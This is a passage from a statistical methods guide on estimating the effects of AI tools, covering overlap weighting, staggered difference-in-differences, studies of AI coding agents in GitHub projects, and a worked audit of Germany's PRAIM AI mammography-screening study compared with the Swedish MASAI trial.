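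Overlap weighting suits decisions about marginal cases, the ones staff already handle both ways. Lu and colleagues recommend tabulating the weighted population's characteristics before looking at outcomes. In the office, the table would show that complex claims get 3% of the weight but make up 20% of the caseload, and a manager could then judge whether the result applies to her decision.

*Barred cases.* Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that methods whose trimming bias vanishes as the sample grows work only when poor overlap arises by chance. Matsouaka and colleagues note that overlap weighting still works when some scores are exactly 0 or 1, but only by giving those cases zero weight, so its estimates provide no information about them either.

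Whichever row applies, the auditor should work out how much harm among the excluded cases would cancel the gain on the others. In the office, the assistant lowers the error rate by 4 points on 80% of claims, so it would have to raise it by 4 × 0.8/0.2 = 16 points on the remaining 20% to cancel that gain. In the raw figures for complex claims, 16 of 40 were wrong with AI and 588 of 1,960 without, a difference of 10 points with a 95% interval from −5 to +25. The interval includes 16, so on this evidence she can't tell the office that compulsory use would reduce errors.

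Some errors may also do more damage than others. If a wrong decision on a complex claim does twice as much damage as one on any other claim, the break-even figure falls from 16 points to 8. The best estimate of the harm is already above 8 points, and the case for not using the assistant on complex claims, or for running the randomised holdout on them first, no longer depends on which estimator she prefers.

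## AI systems introduced at different times in different places

The estimators described so far assume unconfoundedness, which an auditor often cannot defend when caseworkers choose which claims go through the AI. But many organisations introduce AI in stages, so the auditor can compare how outcomes changed in places that received the system with how they changed over the same period in places that had not. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, estimates the effect of having the system, regardless of how staff use it.

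Suppose the ministry in charge of the benefits office runs 200 offices and gives the assistant to 116 of them in the same month. The table shows the change in the error rate, in percentage points, from the month before the rollout to a year later.

| Kind of office | With assistant | Without | Change with | Change without | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 96 | 4 | −4 | −3 | −1 |
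| Rural | 20 | 80 | −5 | −1 | −4 |

The error rate fell by an average of 4.2 points in offices with the assistant and by 1.1 points in the others, so a plain difference-in-differences estimate is a 3.1-point reduction. The true average effect on the 116 offices is a 1.5-point reduction. The plain estimate is too large because most of the offices with the assistant are urban, and urban offices were improving faster anyway.

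### Parallel trends instead of unconfoundedness

The method assumes *parallel trends*: without the AI, the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups. That is false for the 200 offices as a whole but true among urban offices and among rural ones, so it holds conditional on the kind of office. Let $G$ be the month a unit first gets the system and $Y_t(\infty)$ its outcome in month $t$ if it never does. *Conditional parallel trends* for the group that starts in month $g$ is then

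$$E[Y_t(\infty)-Y_{g-1}(\infty)\mid X,\,G=g]=E[Y_t(\infty)-Y_{g-1}(\infty)\mid X,\,C=1],$$

where $C=1$ marks comparison units, which either never get the system or have not got it by month $t$.

Unconfoundedness would require similar urban offices to have the same error rates without the assistant, whereas parallel trends requires only that their error rates change by the same amount. An office may therefore always have had worse paperwork than its neighbours without biasing the estimate. Parallel trends fails if the timing of adoption is related to how outcomes would have changed without the assistant. For example, an office that asks for the assistant after an unusually bad year would probably have improved anyway.

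Auditors usually check whether outcomes in the two groups followed similar trends before adoption. A clear divergence is a strong warning, but similar trends do not prove that they would have stayed similar without the AI system.

### The group-time effect

With several adoption dates, the basic quantity is the *group-time effect*, defined in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018):

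$$ATT(g,t)=E[\,Y_t(g)-Y_t(\infty)\mid G=g\,].$$

A group-time effect is the average effect in month $t$ on the units that started using the AI system in month $g$. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) gives the example of the effect in 2016 on states that first expanded Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, in 2014. The auditor estimates each group-time effect separately and then averages them, for instance over all groups six months after their start.

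The older method, *two-way fixed effects*, fits one regression with a term for every unit and every month. It can use offices that already have the assistant as controls for offices that get it later. If the assistant's effect is still growing in the early offices, the regression subtracts that growth from the later offices' gains.

The doubly robust version of the group-time effect, as Ma and colleagues write it, is

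$$ATT(g,t)=E\left[\left(\frac{\mathbf 1\{G=g\}}{E[\mathbf 1\{G=g\}]}-\frac{C\,\frac{p(X)}{1-p(X)}}{E\big[C\,\frac{p(X)}{1-p(X)}\big]}\right)\big(Y_t-Y_{g-1}-m(X)\big)\right].$$

Here $p(X)$ is the probability that a unit in either group $g$ or the comparison group belongs to $g$, and $m(X)$ is the change in outcome that a regression predicts without the system.

As in any estimate of the effect on treated cases, every adopter has the same weight, and a comparison unit's weight is proportional to $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is its propensity score. This ratio is 0.02 at a score of 0.02, 1 at 0.5, 24 at 0.96 and 99 at 0.99, so only comparison units with scores near 1 can have extreme weights. Low scores are not a problem because the auditor is estimating the effect on adopters and can ignore places unlike any of them.

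In the ministry, each urban office without the assistant has a weight of 24 and each rural one has a weight of 0.25. The weighted average change in these offices' error rates is −2.7 points, and subtracting it from the change in offices with the assistant gives the correct 1.5-point reduction. But the four urban offices carry 83% of the weight, so the 84 comparison offices give only about as much precision as six equally weighted ones. If a strike at one of the four had raised its error rate by 6 points, the estimated reduction would have been 2.8 points.

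### One-sided trimming, and what DR-BC changes

Trimming only the comparison group gives an estimate that doesn't apply to any identifiable group. If the auditor drops the four urban offices without the assistant but keeps the 96 urban offices with it, she compares all 116 adopters with rural offices only and finds a 3.2-point reduction. The true reduction is 1.5 points for all adopters and 4 points for rural adopters.

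Standard software trims this way. By default, `csdid`, a Stata command for group-time effects, drops comparison units with propensity scores of 0.995 or more and keeps every adopter. The csdid documentation's *Trimming and overlap* page warns that the trimmed estimate is not automatically an effect for a new population. The default threshold is lenient, since it allows weights of up to 199.

DR-BC changes only the comparison side of the formula. It trims comparison units with $1-p$ below 0.05 and estimates their contribution from a polynomial in $1-p$, as it does for the ATE. Ma and colleagues applied it to county death rates among adults aged 20 to 64 from 2009 to 2019, when many states expanded Medicaid. They compared counties in states that expanded with counties in states that had not done so by 2019, adjusting for poverty, unemployment, income, sex and ethnicity. These characteristics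 differ between the two sets of states, so some comparison counties have scores close to 1.

DR-BC trimmed 0.8% of comparison observations on average and at most 3.3% for any one group and year. The 95% confidence bands, which jointly cover all the years after expansion, narrowed from an average width of 68 deaths per 100,000 to 17. Neither the untrimmed estimate nor the DR-BC estimate differs significantly from zero, but the narrower bands rule out large effects in either direction.

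The 3.3% understates how much the result depends on extrapolation. If the scores are accurate, expanding counties with scores above 0.95 outnumber comparison counties in that range by at least 19 to 1, and the trimmed comparison counties were the controls for all of them. In the ministry, trimming removes only four comparison offices, under 5% of the total, but those four are the only controls for 83% of the adopters. Ma and colleagues found that the Medicaid estimate was roughly stable across thresholds, which is reassuring, but they clustered the standard errors by county even though states decided whether to expand. If counties in the same state share other changes, even the wider bands are too narrow.

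### Coding tools in open-source projects

The most detailed studies of staggered AI adoption concern software, because public code repositories keep a dated record of changes. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for the configuration files that tell Cursor how to behave in a project, and dated adoption from the first commit (saved change) that touched such a file. Excluding projects with fewer than 10 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) left 806 adopters.

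To choose controls, they modelled adoption in each month with a logistic regression on the project's age, its cumulative history and its activity in each of the previous six months, with measures such as users, pull requests (proposed code changes) and issues. They matched each adopter to the three projects with the closest propensity scores and the same main programming language, which gave 1,380 distinct controls.

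*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used almost the same design to study agents that write and submit whole pull requests, such as Claude Code and Codex. A project's adoption date was the month of its first pull request from an agent. The study separated *agent-first* projects, which showed no sign of an AI code editor, from *editor-first* projects, which had one before the agent. It matched each adopter with up to three controls, then kept only those with the same editor history.

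Both teams estimated effects with an *imputation* method. It fits a regression with project and month terms to all the months without the tool, predicts each adopter's later outcomes as if it had not adopted the tool, and averages the gap between actual and predicted outcomes.

| | Cursor | Agent-first | Editor-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 806 | 401 | 117 |
| Matched controls | 1,380 | 606 | 73 |
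| AUC of the propensity models | 0.83–0.91 | 0.92–0.99 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines of code added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Warnings from automated code checks | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Code complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

(An asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% interval includes zero.)

Projects using Cursor added three to five times as much code in the first month. That gain had disappeared after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity persisted.

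The result on quality depends on the estimator. He and colleagues also computed group-time effects, using the outcome-regression version instead of the doubly robust one. By this estimate, warnings fell by 10% and complexity by 4%, neither significantly. They suggest that this estimator is noisier because many monthly groups contain fewer than 100 projects. But its 95% intervals, −30% to +14% for warnings and −23% to +20% for complexity, both exclude the imputation estimates, so noise in this estimator probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

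Another difference is that the imputation model adjusts for the current number of lines of code, which Cursor itself increases. Deng and Kang (2026), in a paper on doubly robust estimators for staggered introductions, allow characteristics that change over time only if the treatment does not affect them. This adjustment probably does not explain the disagreement, however. Longer code tends to be more complex, so adjusting for length would remove some of the added complexity from the estimate and understate Cursor's total effect. He and colleagues rightly advise caution about the quality results.

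In the study of agents, Agarwal and colleagues included only adopters with at least 10 pull requests from agents, which excludes projects that tried an agent and soon gave it up. Because this rule selects on activity after adoption, it could inflate the estimated gain in speed. They also found some significant differences before adoption. In editor-first projects, complexity was already elevated two months before the first agent pull request, so the agent may not have caused all of the 43% rise.

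Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, avoided the problem of projects choosing when to adopt. Around June 2021, when a preview of GitHub Copilot came out with only some programming languages endorsed, they compared Microsoft's open-source projects in those languages with its projects in other languages. After the release, core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits of their own. Every project in an endorsed language counts as treated, so language is a source of structural non-overlap and no reweighting can adjust for it. The estimate therefore depends on projects in different languages having parallel trends.

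### Almost predictable adopters

An AUC of 0.99 means that the model could almost always tell an adopter from another project by its history. Adopters can still overlap with other projects, because only scores near 1 matter here, and such scores are less common when adopters are rare. Suppose 100 projects adopt in some month, the model compares them with 10,000 others, and the log-odds of adoption are normally distributed with equal variance in the two groups. With an AUC of 0.92, fewer than one adopter in 100 has a score above 0.95. With an AUC of 0.99, about 26 adopters do, compared with an expected 0.4 non-adopters.

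Both teams chose to sample at most 10,000 candidates a month to fit their models, although the pool in the Cursor study held about 800,000. If the calculation included the whole pool, only about 2 of the 100 adopters would score above 0.95, because the pool contains many more projects that resemble them. Using more of the existing data would reduce this kind of weak overlap.

Some of the predictability may also be overfitting. The regression has 57 coefficients, and many months have fewer than 100 adopters. An auditor should recompute the AUC on projects not used to fit the model.

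### Matching is trimming under another name

Neither team describes its design as trimming, but matching also has to handle adopters with few comparable controls. In the ministry, the auditor could match each urban office with the assistant to an urban office without it. If she can reuse controls, each of the four urban controls is matched to 24 adopters and again gets a weight of 24. If she can use each control only once and rejects poor matches, she gets 4 urban pairs and 20 rural ones and loses 92 of the 116 adopters. The estimate from these pairs is a 3.5-point reduction, more than twice the true effect on all adopters, because rural offices make up 83% of the matched adopters but only 17% of all adopters.

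A *caliper* is the largest difference in scores that the analyst allows between matched units. *Rate doubly robust estimation for weighted average treatment effects* (2025) describes weights that mimic one-to-one matching with a caliper and calls the resulting estimand the average treatment effect on matching. *Caliper Synthetic Matching* (2024) notes that a fixed caliper can drop a substantial share of the treated units, which changes the estimand to the effect on those that were feasible to match. It proposes widening the caliper for units without a close neighbour, which keeps every unit but accepts worse matches.

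The Cursor study shows the risk of keeping nearly all adopters. Its main analysis includes 801 of the 806, but in the month before adoption the average adopter had about 10,100 recorded events in its history, compared with about 2,400 for the average matched control. This gap passes the usual balance check because activity varies so widely that the difference is only 0.17 standard deviations. It probably comes from a few very large projects with no comparable control. The regression's project terms remove fixed differences in size, but large projects may also grow differently.

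Agarwal and colleagues kept controls with "similar" scores but give no numerical caliper. Their published sample includes only the 518 adopters that remained at the end, so readers cannot tell how many, if any, were dropped for lack of a match. The 117 editor-first projects have only 73 controls in total, although the design allowed up to three each.

*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026), a study of Java projects, uses a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations of the log-odds. The caliper removed no adopters, since all 90 eligible projects were matched. But eligibility rules had already cut the candidates from 204 to 90, and the analysis software later failed on every snapshot of 16 more, leaving 74. An auditor who looked only at the matching step would miss the loss of nearly two-thirds of the candidates.

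The effects differ between adopters, so it matters which ones remain after matching. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reused the agent study's data, with the same 401 and 117 adopters, and split them by whether the project had committed instructions for its AI tools. Among agent-first projects, complexity rose by 53% in those without instructions and by 27% in those with them. The projects with instructions were also much larger, averaging 4,907 stars against 831. If matching loses large, busy projects, as seems likely, the average will give more weight to the projects where agents harm quality most. *Kernel Balancing* (2016), which describes an alternative to matching, suggests listing the dropped units and examining how the population has changed.

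### Running DR-BC or clipping on the same projects

None of these studies of coding tools uses DR-BC or clipping, and none of the four applications in the paper by Ma and colleagues concerns AI. The coding-tool data would support trying these methods, and an attempt might go like this.

1. Go back to the whole pool of candidates. Group adopters by quarter instead of by month, so that each group has enough projects to fit a model.
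2. Fit the propensity model using only characteristics from before adoption, including language and whether the project already used an AI editor. Leave out current lines of code.
3. Measure outcomes for every candidate with a high score and for a random sample of the rest, and weight the sampled ones up by their known sampling rate. Running code checks on 800,000 projects would be expensive, and low-scoring projects have little weight anyway.
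4. Estimate each group-time effect with the doubly robust formula, first without trimming. Then apply DR-BC with a threshold of 0.05, or clip by replacing $1-p$ with $\max\{1-p,\,b\}$ in the weights.
5. Report the number of adopters with scores above 0.95 next to the number of comparison projects there, and plot the estimate against the threshold.

Dorn derived his clipping rule for the ATE, so using it for changes over time would need separate justification. DR-BC has formulas for this design but requires the regression's errors to change smoothly as scores approach 1. That assumption is doubtful at the top of the range, where a few very large projects may behave unlike those with lower scores.

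The exercise would show whether the quality results hold when all the adopters are kept and the estimand is fixed. That would help resolve the conflicting results from the two estimators in the Cursor study, neither of which is doubly robust.

It would not fix the editor-first comparison if controls are scarce because of structural non-overlap. Some of the 117 projects may be of a kind that nearly always goes on to adopt agents, and then DR-BC would extrapolate from smaller, less active projects. It also would not remove differences that existed before adoption or bring back the projects that the ten-pull-request rule excluded. A new maintainer who brings in an agent and also rewrites the code would still bias every version of the estimate.

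Waiting will make the comparison harder. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and Degueule, 2026) estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents within months of the tools' appearance. As that share rises, the projects that have not adopted become fewer and more unusual, and some of them use AI without leaving a trace (see the section on unrecorded differences). An organisation that controls its own rollout can avoid this difficulty by randomising the order in which its offices start and recording outcomes in all of them before the first one starts.

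## A worked audit: AI-supported breast screening in Germany

In Germany's breast-screening programme, radiologists decided for each woman's X-rays whether to use AI, so the same two radiologists often read some examinations with it and others without. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed 461,818 of these examinations in a study called PRAIM. They reported a cancer detection rate 17.6% higher with AI, and no increase in the share of women called back for further tests. The data and code are public, so an auditor can follow the analysis.

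### What counted as reading with AI

The programme invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. Two radiologists read each examination independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman. PRAIM ran at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023 and involved 119 radiologists.

The AI was built into a *viewer*, the software radiologists use to look at images and file reports. The viewer, made by the German company Vara, tagged the least suspicious examinations, about 57% of the total, as "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" raised an alert only if the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious.

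An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists filed the report in this viewer. That gave 260,739 examinations with AI and 201,079 without. In 59% of the AI group, only one radiologist had used the viewer, so the group combines two levels of exposure to AI.

Vara also updated the software ten times and the AI models three times during the study. Updates can change performance considerably. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of another mammography system. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. The PRAIM estimate is an average over several versions of Vara's product, and the version on sale today may do better or worse.

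### The radiologists who sorted their work

During data collection, the researchers learned from radiologists and from Vara that the choice of viewer sometimes depended on the AI's output. The "normal" tag appeared in the worklist before anyone opened the images. Some radiologists read all the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer at first could not zoom all four images together, which helps with suspicious cases, and because conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had made their notes in the same software.

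Radiologists used the AI viewer on 59% of examinations tagged normal and 53% of the others. All but 45 of the 2,881 cancers were among the others, so even this small gap would have left the AI group with about 13% fewer cancers per woman than the control group if AI had made no difference.

Eisemann and colleagues therefore dropped their original analysis plan. They simulated data that included this sorting habit, tested several methods on it, and adopted the only one that was both unbiased and precise enough. This method uses logistic regression to estimate each examination's propensity score from two confounders, the AI's tag (normal or not) and the *reader set*, the particular two or three radiologists who read the examination. It then applies overlap weighting, which gives more weight to examinations that could plausibly have been in either group.

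The results for real patients did not influence that choice, but the simulation shows only that the method removes the bias the researchers knew about.

### From raw to adjusted

The published counts allow an intermediate adjustment, for the normal tag alone, that the article does not report. For each group, it averages the rates among examinations tagged normal and all others, weighted by their shares of the whole study. For example, recall among examinations not tagged normal was 91.6 per 1,000 with AI and 69.9 without.

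| With AI v without | Raw | Adjusted for tag only | Adjusted for tag and reader set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 v 6.0 | 6.9 v 5.6 | 6.7 v 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 v 38.4 | 46.6 v 36.4 | 37.4 v 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 14.5% v 15.6% | 14.7% v 15.3% | 17.9% v 14.9% |

Adjusting for the tag changes the estimated gain in detection with AI the most. The raw gain is 8%. Adjusting for the tag raises it to 23%, and adding the reader set lowers it to 17.6%, with a 95% interval from 5.7% to 30.8%.

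For recall, by contrast, adjusting for the tag widens the gap, and only the reader-set adjustment reverses it. The final estimate is a 2.5% reduction (interval −6.5% to +1.7%). The control group's rate barely changes between the first column and the last, while the AI group's falls from 44.5 to 37.4. Overlap weighting gives less weight to AI examinations from reader sets that nearly always used the viewer, so those sets must have recalled unusually many women.

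There are two possible explanations for that. Perhaps these radiologists would recall many women whatever software they used, in which case the adjustment correctly removes a difference between radiologists. Perhaps the AI viewer leads its heaviest users to recall more women, in which case the weighting has set aside the examinations where this happened. An auditor can use the records to distinguish the two only if the heavy users also read a fair number of examinations without AI.

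### Reader sets with no comparison

Many reader sets in PRAIM appear in only one group. Of the 547 sets, 387 appear in the AI group and 485 in the control group, so 325 appear in both (387 + 485 − 547). Another 62 always used the AI viewer and 160 never did, which leaves 222 sets, or 41%, with no within-set comparison. The control group covers all 12 sites and the AI group only 11, so at one site nobody in the study read with AI.

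Those 222 sets probably read far fewer than 41% of the examinations. The average set read 844, but the smallest read one, and a set with a single examination can fall in only one group. Some of the missing comparisons are therefore random violations of overlap, and others, such as the site without AI, look structural. An auditor could count the affected women from the public data and should report that number beside the estimate.

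Even sets that appear in both groups can overlap weakly. The set that used the AI viewer most read 8,664 examinations with it. No set read more than 8,939 in total, so this one read at most 275 without AI, and its average propensity score was at least 0.97. To estimate the ATE, each examination it read without AI would need a weight of 32 or more. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, those examinations would include one or two cancers.

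Overlap weighting avoids this by giving each of the 8,664 examinations a weight of about 0.03 or less. The whole set then has no more total weight than a set that read about 1,070 examinations, half of them with the viewer. Sets that always or never used the viewer get a weight of zero.

The 17.6% is therefore the effect among women whose radiologists switched between viewers, with the most weight on those whose radiologists switched most evenly. It is not the effect on all 461,818 women or on the 260,739 whose radiologists used AI. The estimate probably also gives more weight to examinations where only one radiologist used AI. If the two radiologists in a set choose independently, and the set's examinations are split evenly between the groups, each radiologist uses the viewer about 29% of the time. About 83% of that set's AI examinations would then have only one AI reader, compared with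 59% in the study as a whole. These weights hardly represent a programme that told both radiologists to use the viewer every time.

Eisemann and colleagues also estimated the effect of an untested policy of leaving examinations tagged normal unread. They kept the AI group's results but counted every examination tagged normal as negative. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recall was 15.0% lower. The radiologists had recalled 1,905 women in the AI group despite a normal tag and found 20 cancers among them, so the scenario loses few detected cancers. But it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations just as well if those were the only ones they read.

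### Trimming and other checks

As an alternative to overlap weighting, Eisemann and colleagues estimated the ATE by inverse probability weighting with several trimming cut-offs. They report that the results "remained similar", and a supplementary table lists the number of examinations, the detection rate and the recall rate at each cut-off. This is mildly reassuring, but trimming discards the examinations to which overlap weighting gives little weight, so the two methods largely describe the same women. Inverse probability weighting does not provide a comparison for the 222 unmatched sets either, because their examinations, like the benefits office's flagged claims, represent only themselves.

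Adjusting for individual radiologists instead of reader sets is a more demanding check. Overlap is much better at that level, because 110 radiologists appear in the AI group and 117 in the control group, so 108 of the 119 appear in both. If a pair always used AI when reading together, the comparison can come from examinations that each of them read with other colleagues. This assumes that a pair's habits are the sum of its members' habits. The estimated gain in detection was 19.0% (7.4% to 31.8%), and recall was 1.5% lower (−5.4% to +2.6%). The best internal evidence for the result is that it held when so many more radiologists had a comparison.

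The article describes the propensity model as a logistic regression on reader set and tag, and mentions no interaction between them. Without one, the model assumes that the tag shifts the odds of AI use by the same factor in every reader set, but only some radiologists sorted their work by the tag. Eisemann and colleagues also compared examinations within each combination of reader set and tag, which does not need this assumption, and the results were in line with the main analysis.

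Resampling the data is much less informative for an auditor. The estimate stayed at about 17.5% across 1,000 bootstrap samples and 1,000 random subsets of 80% of the examinations, but any bias in the records would be present in all of those samples. The published interval also accounts only for chance differences between examinations, as far as the article describes it. If AI helps some radiologists much more than others, the interval is too narrow for predicting the effect with other radiologists.

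### "No residual confounding"

The article's strongest claim rests on a placebo analysis. The researchers replaced the real use of AI with a placebo intervention, which should have no effect, and ran the same model. The estimated change in detection was 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to +11.6%, and they took this as "indicating no residual confounding".

The interval is too wide to support that. It is nearly as wide as the interval for the main result, and it allows a bias of up to 11.6% in favour of AI or 9.9% against it. The first would leave a true gain of about 5%, since 1.176/1.116 is 1.05, and the second would mean a true gain of about 31%. The analysis rules out, though only narrowly, that the whole gain is an artefact of the method, but a bias large enough to account for half of the gain is well within the interval.

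The design of the placebo also matters, and the article describes it only briefly. If the researchers assigned it at random, or according to reader set and tag, it was unrelated to anything unrecorded, so it would show no effect even if unrecorded differences between examinations had strongly influenced the real choice of viewer. Such a test can find mistakes in the weighting but not a missing confounder.

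Some signs suggest that adjusting for the two confounders may not be enough. The tag puts all examinations not tagged normal into one category, from mildly doubtful to highly suspicious. Within that category, the AI's score was high enough to trigger the safety net for 3.7% of examinations in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. The AI group therefore had a higher proportion of the examinations most likely to show cancer, at least before adjustment for reader set. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large in nearly 200,000 examinations, but differences between sites or model versions might. If the gap persisted after adjustment, it would exaggerate the benefit of AI. The published propensity model includes neither the trigger nor the date. Both AI use and detection could have changed over the 20 months as radiologists gained experience and Vara updated the product.

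Other problems would make the AI look worse than it is. A radiologist who opened an examination in the AI viewer, saw something worrying and switched software to zoom in would have moved a likely cancer into the control group. A radiologist who had already read all the normal-tagged examinations knew that the rest were potentially suspicious. The AI therefore had some influence on control readings of those remaining examinations, and the extra alertness may have raised their detection rate.

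The alert records also help to judge the size of the gain. In the AI group, radiologists changed their minds after a safety-net alert on 1,077 examinations, and 204 of those women had cancer. That is 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the group, compared with an adjusted gain of 1.0. The alerts can have directly added at most 0.8, because in some cases the other radiologist may already have raised the alarm. Eisemann and colleagues therefore go too far in writing that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. The closeness of the two figures makes a gain of about this size credible and suggests that a much larger one would need some other explanation.

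### Who did the study

Vara funded PRAIM and helped design it, collect and interpret the data, and write the article, as Eisemann and colleagues disclose. Three of the 14 authors are Vara employees with stock options, and one of them shares first authorship. Five more are radiologists who took part in the study as Vara's customers, and the senior author, an epidemiologist at the University of Lübeck, has received consulting and speaker fees from the company. Two Lübeck researchers did the statistical analysis, and Vara staff reviewed it.

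None of this makes the estimate wrong, but it makes every decision the researchers took after data collection began more important. The version history of the public analysis code, *Code & supporting documents* (Eisemann and Baltus, 2024), shows that the team first posted the code in March 2024 and revised it three times during peer review. The article justifies its choice of two confounders with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others, but the team added the graph analysis to the code only in October 2024. The graph may have formalised an earlier choice, but it is still weaker evidence than a graph drawn before anyone had seen the results.

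Other people tend to leave out the qualifications when they repeat the figure. Vara's *PRAIM*, a summary on the company's website, puts the number of participants at 500,000 and credits "AI integration" with improving detection by 17.6%.

### Beside a randomised trial

The nearest randomised evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that compared AI-supported screening with standard double reading in 105,915 women (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Software randomly assigned each examination to a group after the X-rays were taken. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's examinations to read. Neither the images nor the radiologists' preferences could therefore influence who got AI, and rolling a die would also have prevented the sorting in Germany.

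| | PRAIM | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided on AI | Radiologists, for each examination | Chance |
| Radiologists per examination | Two, at least one with AI | One for scores 1–9, two for score 10 |
| Women described | Those whose radiologists used both viewers | All women in the trial |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.7 v 5.7 | 6.4 v 5.0 |
| Ratio (95% interval) | 1.18 (1.06–1.31) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
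| Extra invasive cancers per 1,000 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Extra in situ cancers per 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 v 38.3 | 20.9 v 19.4 |

The ratios are close, and their difference is smaller than its standard error. However, the two studies estimate different effects, so MASAI's ratio should not be treated as the true value for PRAIM. In MASAI, the AI gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and roughly nine in ten were then read by one radiologist instead of two, which cut the number of readings by 44%. PRAIM added AI to double reading. MASAI also used a different company's system, and its radiologists had to follow a protocol, whereas those in Germany could ignore the tool. Hernström and colleagues analysed women in their randomly assigned groups, including 342 whose images the software failed to process, so their ratio describes a whole screening policy. The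 baselines differ as well, since the German programme recalled about twice as many women.

PRAIM and MASAI differed more in the kinds of cancer they found than in their detection ratios. About 60% of the extra cancers in PRAIM were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of these would never have caused harm. In MASAI most of the extra cancers were invasive. The detection rate cannot show whether finding more cancers helps women, so researchers also count *interval cancers*, which appear between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that MASAI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This showed that AI-supported screening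 was not much worse, but not that it was better. The PRAIM team left the same question to a later follow-up.

In the meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled PRAIM with four other non-randomised studies. The combined ratio was 1.22, and they rated its certainty very low. They object that the radiologists in PRAIM who opted for AI may differ systematically from those who did not. The reader-set adjustment largely answers this, because it compares the same radiologists with and without the viewer. The harder problem is that those radiologists chose which examinations to read with it.

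### What DR-BC or clipping could add

Neither DR-BC nor clipping could provide a comparison for the 222 unmatched reader sets. DR-BC requires the auditor to remove them first. Clipping would keep them, but their estimates would come entirely from the outcome regression.

Among the other 325 sets, either method could estimate the average effect on all the women those radiologists saw, including the women seen by the heaviest users. Comparing that estimate with the overlap-weighted one would show whether AI works differently for radiologists who rely on it. Recall is the better outcome to start with, because there were 19,330 recalls and only 2,881 cancers, and because the sign of the recall result depends on how the analysis treats the heavy users. A programme planning to make the viewer compulsory would need to know if the estimated effect on recall changed from a small reduction to an increase.

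The public dataset of the same name has a row for each woman, with the reader set, the individual radiologists, the AI's tag, the safety-net trigger, the half-year of screening and the outcomes. An auditor could add the trigger, the half-year and an interaction between reader set and tag to the propensity model before looking at recalls or cancers. She should be cautious about DR-BC's correction, which assumes that the regression's errors change smoothly with the propensity score. In PRAIM the score mostly reflects the habits of particular people. A set that uses AI 97% of the time may work at a different hospital from one that uses it 93% of the time, and the regression's errors for the two may differ. For the largest set, any method would have to rely on at most 275 examinations without AI.

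### Scoring the cases that humans handled alone

All of these corrections depend on Vara's software having computed a prediction for every examination, including the 201,079 that radiologists read without the AI viewer. If it had scored only the examinations read with AI, the records would contain no tag for the control group. An auditor would have seen a detection gain of 8% and 6 more recalls per 1,000 women, and could not have adjusted for the sorting even if radiologists had told her about it. MASAI did not score its control group and did not need to, because randomization had balanced the groups.

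The benefits office could do the same by running its assistant silently on claims that caseworkers decide alone and storing the output. It should keep the raw score as well as any tag, because the tag in PRAIM hides differences among the more suspicious examinations. It should also record which version produced each score, since running a later version on old claims would not recover what caseworkers saw at the time. Better still, it could hide the output until the caseworker has chosen whether to use the assistant, so that her choice could depend on her own view of the claim but not on the assistant's output.

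## When the groups differ in ways the records do not show

Running the assistant silently on every claim would give the auditor the assistant's output for each one, but not the caseworker's view of the claim. A caseworker may hear something on the phone that affects whether they open the assistant. The assisted and unassisted claims then differ in a way that no field captures, and no estimator that relies on unconfoundedness corrects for this.

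### Two exact models and a wrong answer

Suppose the auditor's models describe the recorded data perfectly. Her propensity score is exactly $e(X)$, and her regression gives the exact average outcomes $m_1(X)$ and $m_0(X)$ of the assisted and unassisted cases with characteristics $X$. All the residuals then average zero, and with enough data

$$\begin{aligned}\hat\tau_{\text{DR}}&\to E[\,m_1(X)-m_0(X)\,],\\ E[\,m_1(X)-m_0(X)\,]-\tau&=E\big[(1-e(X))\,\Delta_1(X)+e(X)\,\Delta_0(X)\big],\end{aligned}$$

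where $\Delta_z(X)=E[Y(z)\mid Z=1,X]-E[Y(z)\mid Z=0,X]$ is the gap in the same potential outcome between cases that went through the AI and cases that did not. The second line holds because the true average of $Y(1)$ is $e(X)$ times $m_1(X)$ plus $1-e(X)$ times an average over unassisted cases, which nobody observes. The same reasoning applies to $Y(0)$.

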